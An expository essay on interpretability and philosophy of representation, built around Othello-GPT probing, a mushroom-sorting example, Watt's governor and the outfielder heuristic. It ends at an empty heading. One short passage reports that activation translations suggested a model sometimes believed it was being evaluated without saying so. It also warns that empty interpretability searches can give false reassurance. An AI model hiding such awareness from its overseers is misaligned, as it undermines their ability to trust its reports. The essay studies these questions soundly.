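# Does reliable tracking of an object imply an internal representation that interpretability can find?

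## From reliable behavior to an inner state

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what information the internal states of trained neural networks hold and how those states produce the output. Much of this work relies on an old inference. When a system acts reliably on some feature of the world, people tend to conclude that it represents that feature, meaning that it has an inner state that stands for it. Researchers with access to the internals may then readily conclude that the right tools would find that state.

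The board game Othello offers a clean case. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. Every trapped disc then flips color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to continue transcripts of such games with a legal move. A transcript lists only the square played on each move. It doesn't include the board's layout (for example, that C4 lies below B4), the disc colors or the rules.

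Training on 20 million games of random legal moves reduced how often the network's top choice broke the rules from 93.29% to 0.01%. Memory of past games cannot account for this drop. Li and colleagues repeated the training without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

A person who wanted to name a legal move from such a list would have to reconstruct the board, because a disc can change color many times after a player puts it down. Li and colleagues searched the network's internals and reported that it does the same and holds the board internally. Many people would have predicted this from the 0.01% error rate alone. Whether that prediction is justified depends on several separate claims.

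### Networks, activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Othello-GPT has about 25 million of them, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Training gradually adjusts the parameters so that the outputs fit the data better. Researchers choose the data and the training procedure, but they do not write the resulting solution, so they have to look for it afterwards.

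The calculation runs in stages called layers. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. Parameters are fixed after training, while activations change with every move. So if Othello-GPT holds the current position anywhere, it must be in the activations.

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots. A transformer takes its input as a sequence of tokens. For a chatbot these are words or pieces of words; for Othello-GPT they are moves, drawn from a vocabulary of 60, since the four central squares start out full. Each token position has its own running vector, a list of 512 numbers in this network, and that vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it in two installments. The attention part brings in information from other positions (in Othello-GPT, only earlier ones). The other part, a multi-layer perceptron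 or MLP, then transforms each position on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update in a form equivalent to this, leaving out some rescaling:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. It equals the encoded input plus the outputs of all layers up to and including $\ell$. After the eighth and last layer, Othello-GPT converts the vector at the latest position into a score for each of the 60 moves.

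### State models and transition models

People often ask whether the Othello network has a "world model", but the term has no single agreed definition, as Melanie Mitchell notes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Two meanings matter most.

A state model is an internal representation of how the world is now. In Othello, that is the current contents of each square. A transition model is information about how the world changes when someone acts, such as which discs flip if White plays on a particular square. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting, "world model" usually means a transition model. Researchers write it as $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

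Mitchell relays a comparison by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, also shows where the planets will be relative to one another later. A gravitational simulator can also predict what would happen to Earth's orbit if the Sun were five percent heavier. The map resembles a state model, and only the orrery and the simulator represent change.

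A model of transitions does not guarantee a representation of the current state, or the reverse. A rule book describes transitions but no current state. A network could work out the present board from the list of moves without having a general model of how a move would change an arbitrary board. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about transition models and distinguishes it from work such as the Othello study, which looks for representations of state. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that papers can report strong progress under one meaning of "world model" and still not be comparable with papers that use another.

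### The inference in five steps

With these terms in hand, the passage from reliable behavior to a findable representation of some feature X breaks into five claims.

1. The system acts reliably on X.
2. Its behavior carries information about X.
3. Some internal state carries that information.
4. That state stands for X, and the system uses it as standing for X.
5. Available methods can recover that state.

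Here, a system "acts reliably on X", or tracks X, if its behavior varies appropriately with X across a range of conditions. One thing "carries information" about another, in a weak sense, if the two are statistically dependent, so that observing the first helps someone guess the second. If behavior varies with X, it carries some information about X, so claim 2 follows from claim 1. The worked example below depends on how much information the behavior carries, which this argument does not establish.

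Claim 3, that some internal state carries the information, is close to a truism for a network that computes its output from its activations. If $h(x)$ is all the activations at one layer, across every token position, for an input $x$, and $g$ is the rest of the computation, then the output is $g(h(x))$. When two inputs lead to different outputs, their activations must differ too, because $g$ gives only one output for each set of activations. More generally, by the data processing inequality, the output can carry no more information about X than the activations do. This still holds if the output is randomly sampled, as long as the randomness is independent of X.

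The argument requires everything that shapes the behavior to pass through the activations. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of the concept of representation, gives the example of a walking robot whose legs suit many kinds of ground. The robot can cope with rough terrain although its controller holds no information about the terrain's texture. Othello-GPT has no body that could shape its behavior in this way, so claim 3 holds for networks of its kind.

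The argument also establishes very little. The list of moves completely determines the board, so the encoded input contains full information about the board before the first layer processes it. The network's output, 60 scores for the next move, contains everything about the board that the behavior reveals. Neither the input nor the output is what anyone means by an inner board. The argument doesn't show that the information sits in one place, either; it may be scattered over thousands of numbers in a form no person would recognize. Baker and colleagues describe a permissive usage, common in machine learning, on which "any (non-constant) function" of some data counts as a representation of it. On that usage, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The usage is harmless as long as nobody draws conclusions that need a stronger sense of representation.

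Claim 4 is the stronger claim. Baker and colleagues separate several properties that people often conflate when they use the word "representation". Information can be useful for a task but be in an unusable format. For example, signals from the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process them much further before it can act on that identity. Information can also be relevant and easy to read out but have no effect on what the system does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly sets three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property: the pattern correlates with the property, the network uses the pattern, and the pattern could misrepresent the property.

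Reliable behavior does not guarantee these extra ingredients, because very different computations can produce the same behavior. One Othello network might work out the color of every disc and use the result to find the legal moves. Another might apply many heuristics, narrow rules that each give the right answer in a limited set of cases, such as a rule that square F5 is usually open to Black once certain squares have appeared in the transcript in a certain order. With enough such rules, the second network might match the first on every game in a test set without any internal state that represents the whole board. Barez and colleagues make the general point about benchmark scores that two models can agree in all their inputs and outputs even though one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. Mistakes can be inconclusive too. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann,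 Queloz and Freitas, 2026) argues that a network's mistakes can make it seem to lack a coherent map when it has a good one and sometimes loses track of its position on it.

Claim 4 contains two questions, which the essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* separates using a distinction from philosophy. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that does the representing, such as a pattern of activations, and the content is what it represents, such as a black disc on D4. A researcher may find a vehicle and still be wrong about its content.

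The last claim is about the researcher's tools. The most common is the probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen variable from activations. A probe can fail for reasons unrelated to the network's competence. Baker and colleagues observe that any such test checks both whether the information is present and whether it is in the format the tool can read. A null result therefore doesn't rule out that the information is present in another format.

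### Four values, two actions

The same perfect behavior can come from different inner states. For example, imagine a sorting machine that photographs mushrooms on a conveyor belt. Four species arrive in equal numbers, and the machine must discard the two poisonous ones and keep the two edible ones. Two designs could do this, each with one inner state that alone determines the action.

| Species | Correct action | Inner state, sorter A | Inner state, sorter B |
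|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap | Discard | 1 | 0 |
| Fly agaric | Discard | 2 | 0 |
| Chanterelle | Keep | 3 | 1 |
| Porcini | Keep | 4 | 1 |

Both sorters are right every time, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the belt. Identifying the species takes two bits of information (four equally likely options), and choosing the action takes one (two options). Perfect performance therefore guarantees one bit in the inner state. Sorter B has only that bit, while sorter A has both bits needed to identify the species.

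Both machines handle all four species correctly, but sorter B does not recognize the four species at the point of decision, where nothing distinguishes a death cap from a fly agaric. A researcher who looked there for a death-cap state would not find one, even with better tools. If sorter B is a network, its early layers will probably still carry information about the species from the photograph, and a probe could read it there even though the machine's decision never depends on it.

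The decision state needs at least as many values as the task has actions. If the owner wants chanterelles and porcini in separate crates, there are three actions, so the state needs at least three values. With four crates it needs at least four, and perfect behavior implies the full distinction only in that case.

Reinforcement learning theory calls such groupings state abstractions, which are functions that map many states of the world to fewer abstract ones. David Abel's *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses an established result that grouping states by their best action gives the smallest description that still preserves optimal behavior. Sorter B groups states this way. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) places this grouping at the coarse end of a hierarchy and bisimulation at the fine end. Bisimulation merges two states only if they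 match in their rewards and in what follows from each action.

In Othello, too, two different boards can allow exactly the same legal moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took a small sequence model that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained it further to output the board itself. Its boards were often wrong, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the true board. They write that the model often recovers "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal. Sorter B would produce roughly the same kind of answer if someone asked it to name the species. This evidence is indirect because the test measures the model's behavior after further training, not the internal states it had before.

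A network can, however, learn more distinctions than its behavior requires. Beckmann and colleagues studied a 48-layer transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. The map has 4,516 intersections, but they fall into just 104 groups when sorted by which next moves are legal, so 104 distinct states would be enough to name a legal next turn. The network nonetheless distinguishes individual intersections. For 99.6% of them, Beckmann and colleagues could tell from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. One likely reason is that the task involves more than the next turn. Two intersections with the same exits lead to different places, and a taxi with a destination has to end up at the right one. We can infer from reliable behavior the minimum number of distinctions a system needs, but we have to inspect its internals to find out how many more it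 learned in training.

### Why the answer matters for reading AI systems

Some safety researchers hope to read what an AI system knows or aims at from its activations, because its words may not reveal it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into English. When the AI company Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the translations suggested that the model sometimes thought it was being evaluated and did not say so. Demand for such readings is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that investigations of misbehavior often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

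An audit of this sort can go wrong in two directions. The more dangerous is false reassurance. Barez and colleagues list verifying that a model lacks a capability among the tasks for which researchers most need to look inside, since behavioral tests can only confirm that a capability is present. But an empty search is good evidence of absence only if the capability would have required a separate inner state that the search could detect. An inspector who opened sorter B, found no state for death caps and certified that the machine could not pick them out for removal would be wrong, because it removes every death cap on the belt. The opposite mistake is to find that the early layers distinguish the species and conclude that the machine treats the two poisonous mushrooms differently.

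## What makes an inner state a representation

A state inside a network can carry information about X without standing for X. Philosophers disagree about what else the state needs, but most proposals draw on four criteria:

- Information: the state carries information about X.
- Use: the system uses the state because it carries that information.
- Structural correspondence: the arrangement of the states mirrors the arrangement of the things they stand for.
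- Error: the state can be wrong about X.

All four concern explicit representations, which are identifiable inner states. (Tacit representation, which philosophers attribute to a system because of how it is disposed to behave, involves no such state.)

### Tree rings, a fuel float and a map

Information is the easiest criterion to satisfy. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines it as a difference in probability. An item in state F carries "correlational information" about another item's being in state G if

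$$P(G \mid F) \neq P(G)$$

Finding 42 rings in a trunk makes it far more likely that the tree is 42 years old. The rings therefore carry information about its age, even if nobody counts them.

Shea adds that a correlation is worth relying on only if it holds for a single underlying reason. Someone who has learned from young trees that rings match years can apply the rule to a tree with 42 rings, because young and old trees add rings in the same way. Suppose instead that a certain shade of green indicates harmful bacteria on meat and happens to indicate a plant toxin on leaves. Someone who fell ill from green meat and then avoided green leaves would be right only by luck.

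The tree uses its rings without using the information they carry about its age. It moves water through the outer rings, and would do so just as well if the number of rings had nothing to do with years. Yetman (2025) makes the same distinction in *Representation in large language models* with the example of a person who soaks up spilled milk with a map of Toronto. That person uses the map but not its information about the streets.

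A car's fuel gauge meets the criterion of use only because a driver reads it. A float in a generator's main tank can meet it without a person. Suppose a controller switches to a reserve tank when the float drops near the bottom. The designer connected the float to the controller because its height tracks the fuel level, so the controller uses the float for the information it carries. If the float sticks at the top, the controller doesn't switch tanks, and the engine stalls when the main tank runs out. The float's position is then wrong about the fuel level, and this error explains the stall.

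Without some notion of use, it is hard to say what an error would be. Baker and colleagues give the example of an object that happens to look like a face and produces the same activity in a face-sensitive area of the brain as a real face does. If representing meant only carrying information, the activity would represent that a face or a face-like object is present, which is correct. The activity is an error if we assume that the area's function is to detect faces, or that the rest of the brain uses the activity as a sign of a face.

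A map has something that a single float mostly lacks, which is many parts whose relations matter. Shea defines structural correspondence as follows. Take a relation V between inner states, such as distance on paper, and a relation H between things in the world, such as distance on the ground. The two correspond if there is a function $f$, assigning a thing to each state, such that for every pair of states

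$$V(v_i, v_j) \leftrightarrow H(f(v_i), f(v_j))$$

For example, two dots on the map are within five centimeters of each other exactly when the towns they stand for are within five kilometers of each other.

| Criterion | Tree rings | Generator's float | Map in a driver's hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes, about the tree's age | Yes, about the fuel level | Yes, about the streets |
| Use | Not by the tree | Yes, by the controller | Yes, by the driver |
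| Structural correspondence | Yes, the order of rings matches the order of years | Yes, a higher float matches more fuel | Yes, distances on paper match distances on the ground |
| Error | Only if someone dates the tree by its rings | Yes, if the float sticks | Yes, if it shows a street in the wrong place |

All three cases have a structural correspondence, but so does almost anything. Shea points out that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, a parade ground in London, already corresponded to the towns and mountains of India before the British surveyed the country. If we assign each pebble to a town arbitrarily and call two pebbles "linked" whenever their towns are near each other, the links match which towns are near each other. But nobody could use the pebbles to find their way around India, because they would need a map of India to know which pebbles are linked.

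### Ramsey's challenge

The generator's float carries information about the fuel level, the controller uses that information, and the information can be wrong. Yet someone could describe the device completely without mentioning representation. When the fuel falls, the float drops and closes a switch, which opens a valve. It is unclear what we add by saying that the float represents the fuel level.

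Anyone who calls an inner state a representation has to say what job it does in the system that makes it one, and how its content is relevant to that job. Ramsey (2007) calls this the "job description challenge" in *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*. He compares someone who fails to meet it to a biologist who claims that some structure is a pump, but whose only explanation is that it absorbs a chemical. Calling that structure a pump is a mistake, because it is a sponge.

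Ramsey separates the question of what makes a state a representation from the question of how it gets its content. A compass needle is about magnetic north because its position depends on magnetic north, but it serves as a representation by informing a traveler. There is no traveler inside a brain or a network, and a theorist who adds an inner reader to interpret the states has assumed the capacity that needed explaining. Saying only that a state reliably responds to X and affects what happens next describes an ordinary link in a causal chain. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* recounts Ramsey's example of the firing pin in a gun, which responds reliably to the trigger although nobody thinks it represents the trigger.

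Ramsey holds that map-like and model-like states can meet the challenge, but states that merely indicate something cannot. On his view, the float would be a relay. (Philosophers have had a similar dispute about the governor that regulates a steam engine's speed.) In 2007 he concluded that representation had a real explanatory role mainly in classical theories, which treat thought as computation over symbols, and mostly had none in newer ones, including the neural network theories of the time. His conclusion was about those theories, so it doesn't settle what a network trained today contains, but the challenge still applies. If a direction in a network's activations responds to a black disc on D4 and makes certain moves more likely, it may still be only a relay.

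Ward (2026) extends the challenge to states that direct behavior, such as goals. Ward answers that such a state represents an outcome only if it can help bring about that outcome through different kinds of behavior. A state that always triggers the same movement would not qualify.

### Correspondences that a system exploits

Shea starts from the idea that representations are meant to explain how a system reaches the same outcome from many starting points. He requires that the system produce the outcome robustly across varied conditions, and that this behavior has been stabilized by evolution, by learning from feedback, or by its contribution to the system's own survival.

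Shea's simplest example is a device that moves along a line until it reaches a power source. One component correlates with the device's position and another with the source's. A third component subtracts one from the other to get the remaining distance, which sets the device's speed. A description of the circuits would cover every step of any one trip. But to explain why the device reaches the source wherever it starts, we need to know how its components relate to the line and the source. According to Shea, those relations are what the components represent.

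This also limits what counts as content. If a lamp stands at one end of the bench, the first component correlates with both brightness and position. Brightness helps explain the device's success only because it correlates with position, so Shea counts only position as the content.

He treats structural correspondence in the same way. It matters only if the system exploits it, which requires three things. The system's processing must respond systematically to the relation between the inner states. The corresponding relation in the world must matter for the system's task. And the correspondence itself must directly help explain why the system succeeds.

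Rats seem to meet these conditions. Their brains contain place cells, neurons that each fire when the animal is at a particular spot, and cells for neighboring spots tend to activate one another. Before a rat sets off, these cells often fire in sequences that match a route it is about to take. The evidence suggests that the rat uses these sequences to plan. In a simplified version of the process, it compares several sequences that end at the food and follows the shortest. This works only because cells that activate one another stand for places close together.

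Vervet monkeys show the difference between exploiting a correlation and exploiting a structure. They have separate alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Someone could order the calls by how high off the ground each predator usually is. But a monkey that hears the eagle call responds without comparing it to the other calls. It exploits the correlation between call and predator, and the correspondence with height plays no part in its behavior.

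Shea's account is more permissive than Ramsey's, because a correlation can be enough for representation if it explains the system's success. This difference matters for neural networks, where many findings concern a single direction that varies with a single property. Such a direction could count as a representation for Shea but would look like a relay to Ramsey.

### Testing language models for information, use and error

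Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned information, use and error into tests for representation in language models. She offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. In her imaginary motivating example, BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. Checking that explanation requires knowing what it would mean for BERT to represent a word's part of speech.

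For information, Harding relies on probes. The mutual information between a property $Z$ and the activations $h$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ minus the uncertainty that remains once $h$ is known:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

A probe's expected prediction loss can't be lower than the uncertainty about a property that remains once the activations are known, so a low loss sets a minimum on how much information the activations carry about that property. For example, if a property $Z$ has two equally likely values, its entropy $H(Z)$ is one bit. If a probe predicts $Z$ with an expected loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about it.

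The test for use is an intervention that Harding calls "ablate". The researcher changes the activations so that they carry less information about the property and leaves everything else unchanged. If the model's output gets worse, the model was using the information. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so the change has to reduce it for every plausible probe. It is also difficult to change one property alone, because the same activations carry many. For example, a model may need both the number of each noun and the grammatical structure of the sentence to choose "waves" over "wave" after "The man with the children", and erasing one can damage the other.

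The idea behind error is that a wrong state makes the rest of the system treat the input as something it is not. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives an example in which a network has to compare two relations, one of which is whether two faces show the same expression. If the state that normally marks the faces as matching appears when their expressions differ, it is natural to say that the network misrepresents them, and this helps explain its wrong answer.

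Yetman drops this last criterion because errors in a representation don't always correspond to failures in behavior. If a map of Toronto is right about the highways and wrong about everything else, a driver who stays on the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. A driver who holds a perfect map upside down will reliably get lost. This is correct, but it's a weak reason to drop the criterion. Harding requires only that error be possible, and allows that it need not always harm performance, as with the highway map's many errors on that trip.

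Yetman proposes instead that four conditions are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behavior related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behavior.

Yetman argues that language models have such states, and tries to rule out that they are giant look-up tables, which store inputs with their outputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, so a model that only looked things up should fail on new cases. Yetman cites a 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave a GPT model 60 examples of color codes with their names and then tested it on a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, against 13% when the researchers paired codes and names at random.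 When they instead shifted all the codes systematically, which made every pairing unfamiliar but preserved the relations between the colors, the model scored 36%.

This is good evidence against a plain look-up table, but weaker evidence for representation. In another of Yetman's examples, Maha has to drive to her children's school from a place she has never started from before. If she arrives, she may have used a map, but she may instead have tried every road, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to work in that neighborhood. Yetman concludes that no behavior can prove that a representation is present, so we have to examine the network's internals.

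### When a language model mirrors the world

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey a wider range of theories, considering whether a model's states carry information about the world, whether they cause its behavior, whether it reasons with them in ways familiar from everyday psychology, whether the structure of the states mirrors the world, and whether the states arose through something like natural selection. They argue that language models meet all five conditions, with training serving as the selection process, and conclude that the models have robust internal representations. They leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires.

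They use Othello-GPT to explain why information and causation need separate evidence. The network's activations might record only the list of moves, and training might result in a probe that computes the board from that list using the rules of Othello. The probe would then succeed even though the network did not represent the board. They therefore also rely on experiments that edit the activations and check whether the network's moves change. Their evidence for structure comes from other studies, on how language models handle colors and directions. Showing that each condition is met by some state does not establish that any single state meets several of them.

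Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that the evidence on structure is incomplete even taken alone. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that words for similar colors produce similar activations in BERT and two related models. The match with human color perception was modest but statistically significant. It could be a coincidence, since correspondences are easy to find. It could also be a side effect of learning from text alone, because people use words for similar colors in similar ways. The activations may mirror patterns of word use, which in turn mirror the colors, and it is then unclear whether they represent the word use or the colors.

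One of the two tests Williams takes from Shea is that the model's processing has to be sensitive to the relations between its inner states. If the neurons in a brain differed slightly in hue, those differences might correspond to something in the world, but they would fail this test because nothing in the brain responds to them. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, suggests that transformers have the machinery for this, because their attention heads compute how pairs of activations relate to each other. Williams also cites Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that some language models get from a country to its capital by adding a particular vector to their activations. When the researchers took this vector from a question about Poland and added it elsewhere, it moved "China" toward "Beijing" and "Somalia" toward "Mogadishu", although in 37% of cases it had no effect.

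The other test is whether the correspondence helps explain the model's success. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that wouldn't help the frog catch flies. For a language model, this depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people, unaware of the change, went on writing "Warsaw". "Warsaw" would still be the right answer for a model whose only task is to predict text, but the wrong one for a model whose task is to give true answers. Williams argues that training history decides which task a model has. Models that have only learned to predict the next word have the task of predicting text, but those trained further on human ratings of helpfulness and honesty can acquire the task of giving true answers. There is therefore more reason to expect these further-trained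 models to mirror the world itself.

Williams also describes an experiment that would distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would adjust a model's activations to match either the actual pairs of countries and capitals or the words that most often occur together. These can differ because "Australia" may appear with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". The adjustment that improves performance more would show which correspondence the model exploits.

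A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues came close. In the older models DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, they pushed the activations for a city away from its true coordinates, and the models got worse at naming the city's country. But they did not test the rival explanation. They also scored answers by whether they were true, although both models had learned only to predict text.

### What an experimenter would have to show

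Suppose a researcher claims that a pattern of activations in Othello-GPT represents the contents of square D4. To show that the activations carry information about the square, the researcher would have to use a probe to predict its contents from the activations in games the probe has not seen. The predictions would have to be more accurate than guesses based only on how often D4 is black at that stage of a game.

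To show that the network uses its information about D4, the researcher would have to erase that information, leave the information about other squares intact, and find that the network makes more illegal moves when a move's legality depends on D4. The researcher would also need a comparison, such as an equally large random change to the activations, to rule out general damage to the network.

The error condition requires games in which the activations encode the wrong color for D4 and the network moves as if that color were right. Correcting the activations should then correct the move. Harding proposes interventions of this kind, which she calls "modify" and "correct".

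A claim of structural correspondence would concern many squares together. The researcher might find that the patterns for neighboring squares are more alike than those for distant ones. For the claim to hold, the network's processing would also have to respond to this similarity, and its play would have to improve as the patterns match the board more closely. That improvement would have to be larger than the improvement from a closer match to a rival structure, such as the order in which squares usually fill up.

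Ramsey's challenge has no agreed experimental test, but one of Yetman's arguments suggests what to look for. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder by many routes. If it has a goal and a sense of the layout, these explain every route, whereas an explanation in terms of nerves and muscles would differ for each one. Likewise, if a pattern in the activations represents D4, changing it from white to black should change the network's prediction for every move whose legality depends on the color of D4, and for no other moves, even in positions that are rare in training. If each of these effects needed its own explanation, calling the pattern a representation of D4 would add little to the causal account.

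## How feedback can track an object without predicting it

Some reliable behavior needs very little inside. Philosophers' favorite example is the governor that James Watt adapted from windmills in the late eighteenth century to keep steam engines at a steady speed. An engine speeds up when someone disconnects a machine it was driving and slows down when someone connects another. The governor corrects both changes:

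1. The engine turns a flywheel, which turns a vertical spindle.
2. Two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends hang from the spindle. The faster it spins, the higher they swing.
3. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve. As the arms rise, the valve closes further.
4. With less steam the engine slows, the arms drop, and the valve opens again.

An engineer could also keep the engine's speed steady with a device that repeatedly measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, measures the steam pressure, calculates how far to move the valve, and moves it. Both devices would work, but only this one calculates anything. The philosopher Tim van Gelder drew this contrast in a 1995 article, *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, and suggested that minds may have more in common with Watt's device.

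### Does the governor represent the engine's speed?

Van Gelder accepted a common definition of a representation as a state that stands in for something else and so lets the system behave appropriately toward it. He gave four reasons against saying that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, though he admitted that it is tempting to say so. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel sets out these reasons and replies to each.

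The first argument against treating the governor as representational was that standard explanations of it never mention representations. Bechtel answers that these explanations rely on the idea without using the word. The speed of a flywheel can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put information about the speed into a form that the valve linkage could use. Someone who didn't see that the arms' angle registers the speed would not understand why the device works.

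Van Gelder also argued that a mere correlation between angle and speed would not make one a representation of the other. Bechtel agrees, but points out that here the valve uses the correlation. Van Gelder questioned the correlation itself too, because the arms take time to move, so their angle lags whenever the speed changes. Bechtel considers this lag a small misrepresentation, and says any account of representation has to allow for misrepresentation.

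Van Gelder thought the deepest objection was that the arms and the engine continuously determine each other's behavior. He called representation "just the wrong sort of conceptual tool" for such a relationship. Bechtel sees no conflict, since a state can stand in for something and also help to change it.

Another philosopher, Anthony Chemero, asked what talk of representation adds once we have the equations. If $\varphi$ is the angle of the arms and $\omega$ the engine's speed, the arms obey

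$$\frac{d^2\varphi}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\varphi\,\sin\varphi - \frac{g}{l}\sin\varphi - r\frac{d\varphi}{dt}$$

where $n$ depends on the gearing, $g$ is gravitational acceleration, $l$ is the length of the arms and $r$ is the friction at the hinges. The spin drives the arms outward, gravity pulls them back and friction slows them. Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, adopts an answer by Nielsen, who solved the equation for the speed:

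$$\omega = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{\dfrac{d^2\varphi}{dt^2} + \dfrac{g}{l}\sin\varphi + r\dfrac{d\varphi}{dt}}{\cos\varphi\,\sin\varphi}}$$

On this view, the equation describes what the arms represent. While the engine is changing speed, the arms' angle alone does not determine the engine's speed, but the angle, its rate of change and its acceleration together determine it exactly.

This answers the complaint about lag well, but it shows only that the motion of the arms carries the information. The linkage sets the valve's opening by the angle of the arms, so the valve doesn't use everything an observer could work out with Nielsen's formula. Even a device this simple can carry decodable information that it doesn't use.

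Bechtel and van Gelder agree about how every part of the governor moves. The angle of its arms meets the criteria of information, use and error for a representation, as the generator's float did. But by Ramsey's stricter standard, the arms look like a relay. No measurement of the governor would settle which definition of representation to adopt.

It matters more here that nobody needs to credit the governor with a prediction. At most it has a state model with one variable, the engine's current speed. It has no part that works out in advance how the engine will respond to more steam. (Whether a good regulator must still contain a model in some weaker sense is a question for mathematical theorems.)

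Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, accepts that the governor has no representations but finds little reason to think that brains resemble it. He also notes that van Gelder's own account of cognition allows representations in such varied forms that it is hard to say why the governor should not have them too.

### Catching a ball without knowing where it will land

A baseball outfielder has a harder task than the governor. The fielder has a few seconds to reach the place where the ball will land. One way is to predict the landing point from the early part of the flight and run there. In 1968 Chapman described another way, which requires no prediction.

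Suppose that a ball flies straight toward a fielder, starting at the fielder's eye level, and ignore air resistance. It has horizontal speed $v$ and returns to eye level after $T$ seconds. Its height above eye level at time $t$ is then

$$y = \frac{g}{2}\,t\,(T-t)$$

If the fielder is standing at the landing point, the ball still has a horizontal distance of $v(T-t)$ to cover. The tangent of its elevation angle $\alpha$, the angle at which the fielder looks up at it, is the height divided by that distance:

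$$\tan\alpha = \frac{\tfrac{g}{2}\,t\,(T-t)}{v\,(T-t)} = \frac{g}{2v}\,t$$

The factor $T-t$ cancels, so the tangent grows at the constant rate $g/(2v)$. When $v$ is 20 meters per second, this rate is 9.81/40, or about 0.245 per second, however high the batter hit the ball.

For a fielder standing anywhere else, the rate changes during the flight. If the fielder stands $D_0$ from the batter and the ball will land a distance $d$ in front of the fielder, differentiating the tangent twice gives

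$$\frac{d^2(\tan\alpha)}{dt^2} = -\frac{g\,d\,D_0}{D^3}$$

where $D$ is the current horizontal distance to the ball. Researchers call this quantity the optical acceleration. It is negative if the ball will fall short of the fielder and positive if it will fly over (when $d$ is negative). The table shows a ball that travels at 20 meters per second and lands after three seconds, 60 meters from the batter.

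| Fielder | Tangent after 1 s | Tangent after 2 s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands at 60 m | 0.245 | 0.491 | Ball arrives at eye level |
| Stands at 75 m | 0.178 | 0.280 | Ball lands 15 m in front |
| Stands at 45 m | 0.392 | 1.962 | Ball flies over |
| Starts at 75 m, runs in at 5 m/s | 0.196 | 0.392 | Ball arrives at eye level |

The running fielder in the last row and the fielder at the landing point both see the tangent grow steadily. This suggests the rule that a fielder should run so that the optical acceleration stays at zero. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* (Frazier, Jamone and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which the fielder speeds up or slows down in proportion to the optical acceleration.

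The rule works because the height of the ball, its distance and the tangent are tied together at every moment:

$$D = \frac{y}{\tan\alpha}$$

When the ball comes back to eye level, $y$ is zero. If the fielder has kept the tangent growing steadily, the tangent is well above zero at that moment, so the distance must be zero and the fielder is at the ball. The fielder can also run there at a constant speed, because if the tangent grows from zero at a constant rate $c$, the distance is $g(T-t)/(2c)$, which shrinks at a constant rate.

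The fielder can follow this procedure without knowing the ball's speed, its flight time, the strength of gravity or the landing point. The sign of the optical acceleration indicates which way to correct, but the value doesn't determine the landing point, because the same value can come from a small error with the ball close by or a large error with the ball far away.

A simulated fielder whose controller follows this rule would reach the landing point of every ball within its range. But a researcher who searched the controller for a state that represents the landing point would find only a state that represents the optical acceleration. A probe on the fielder's visual system might still predict the landing point, if the images carry enough information to compute it. As with the mushroom sorter, the probe's success would not show that the fielder's decision depends on the landing point.

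### Evidence from people who catch

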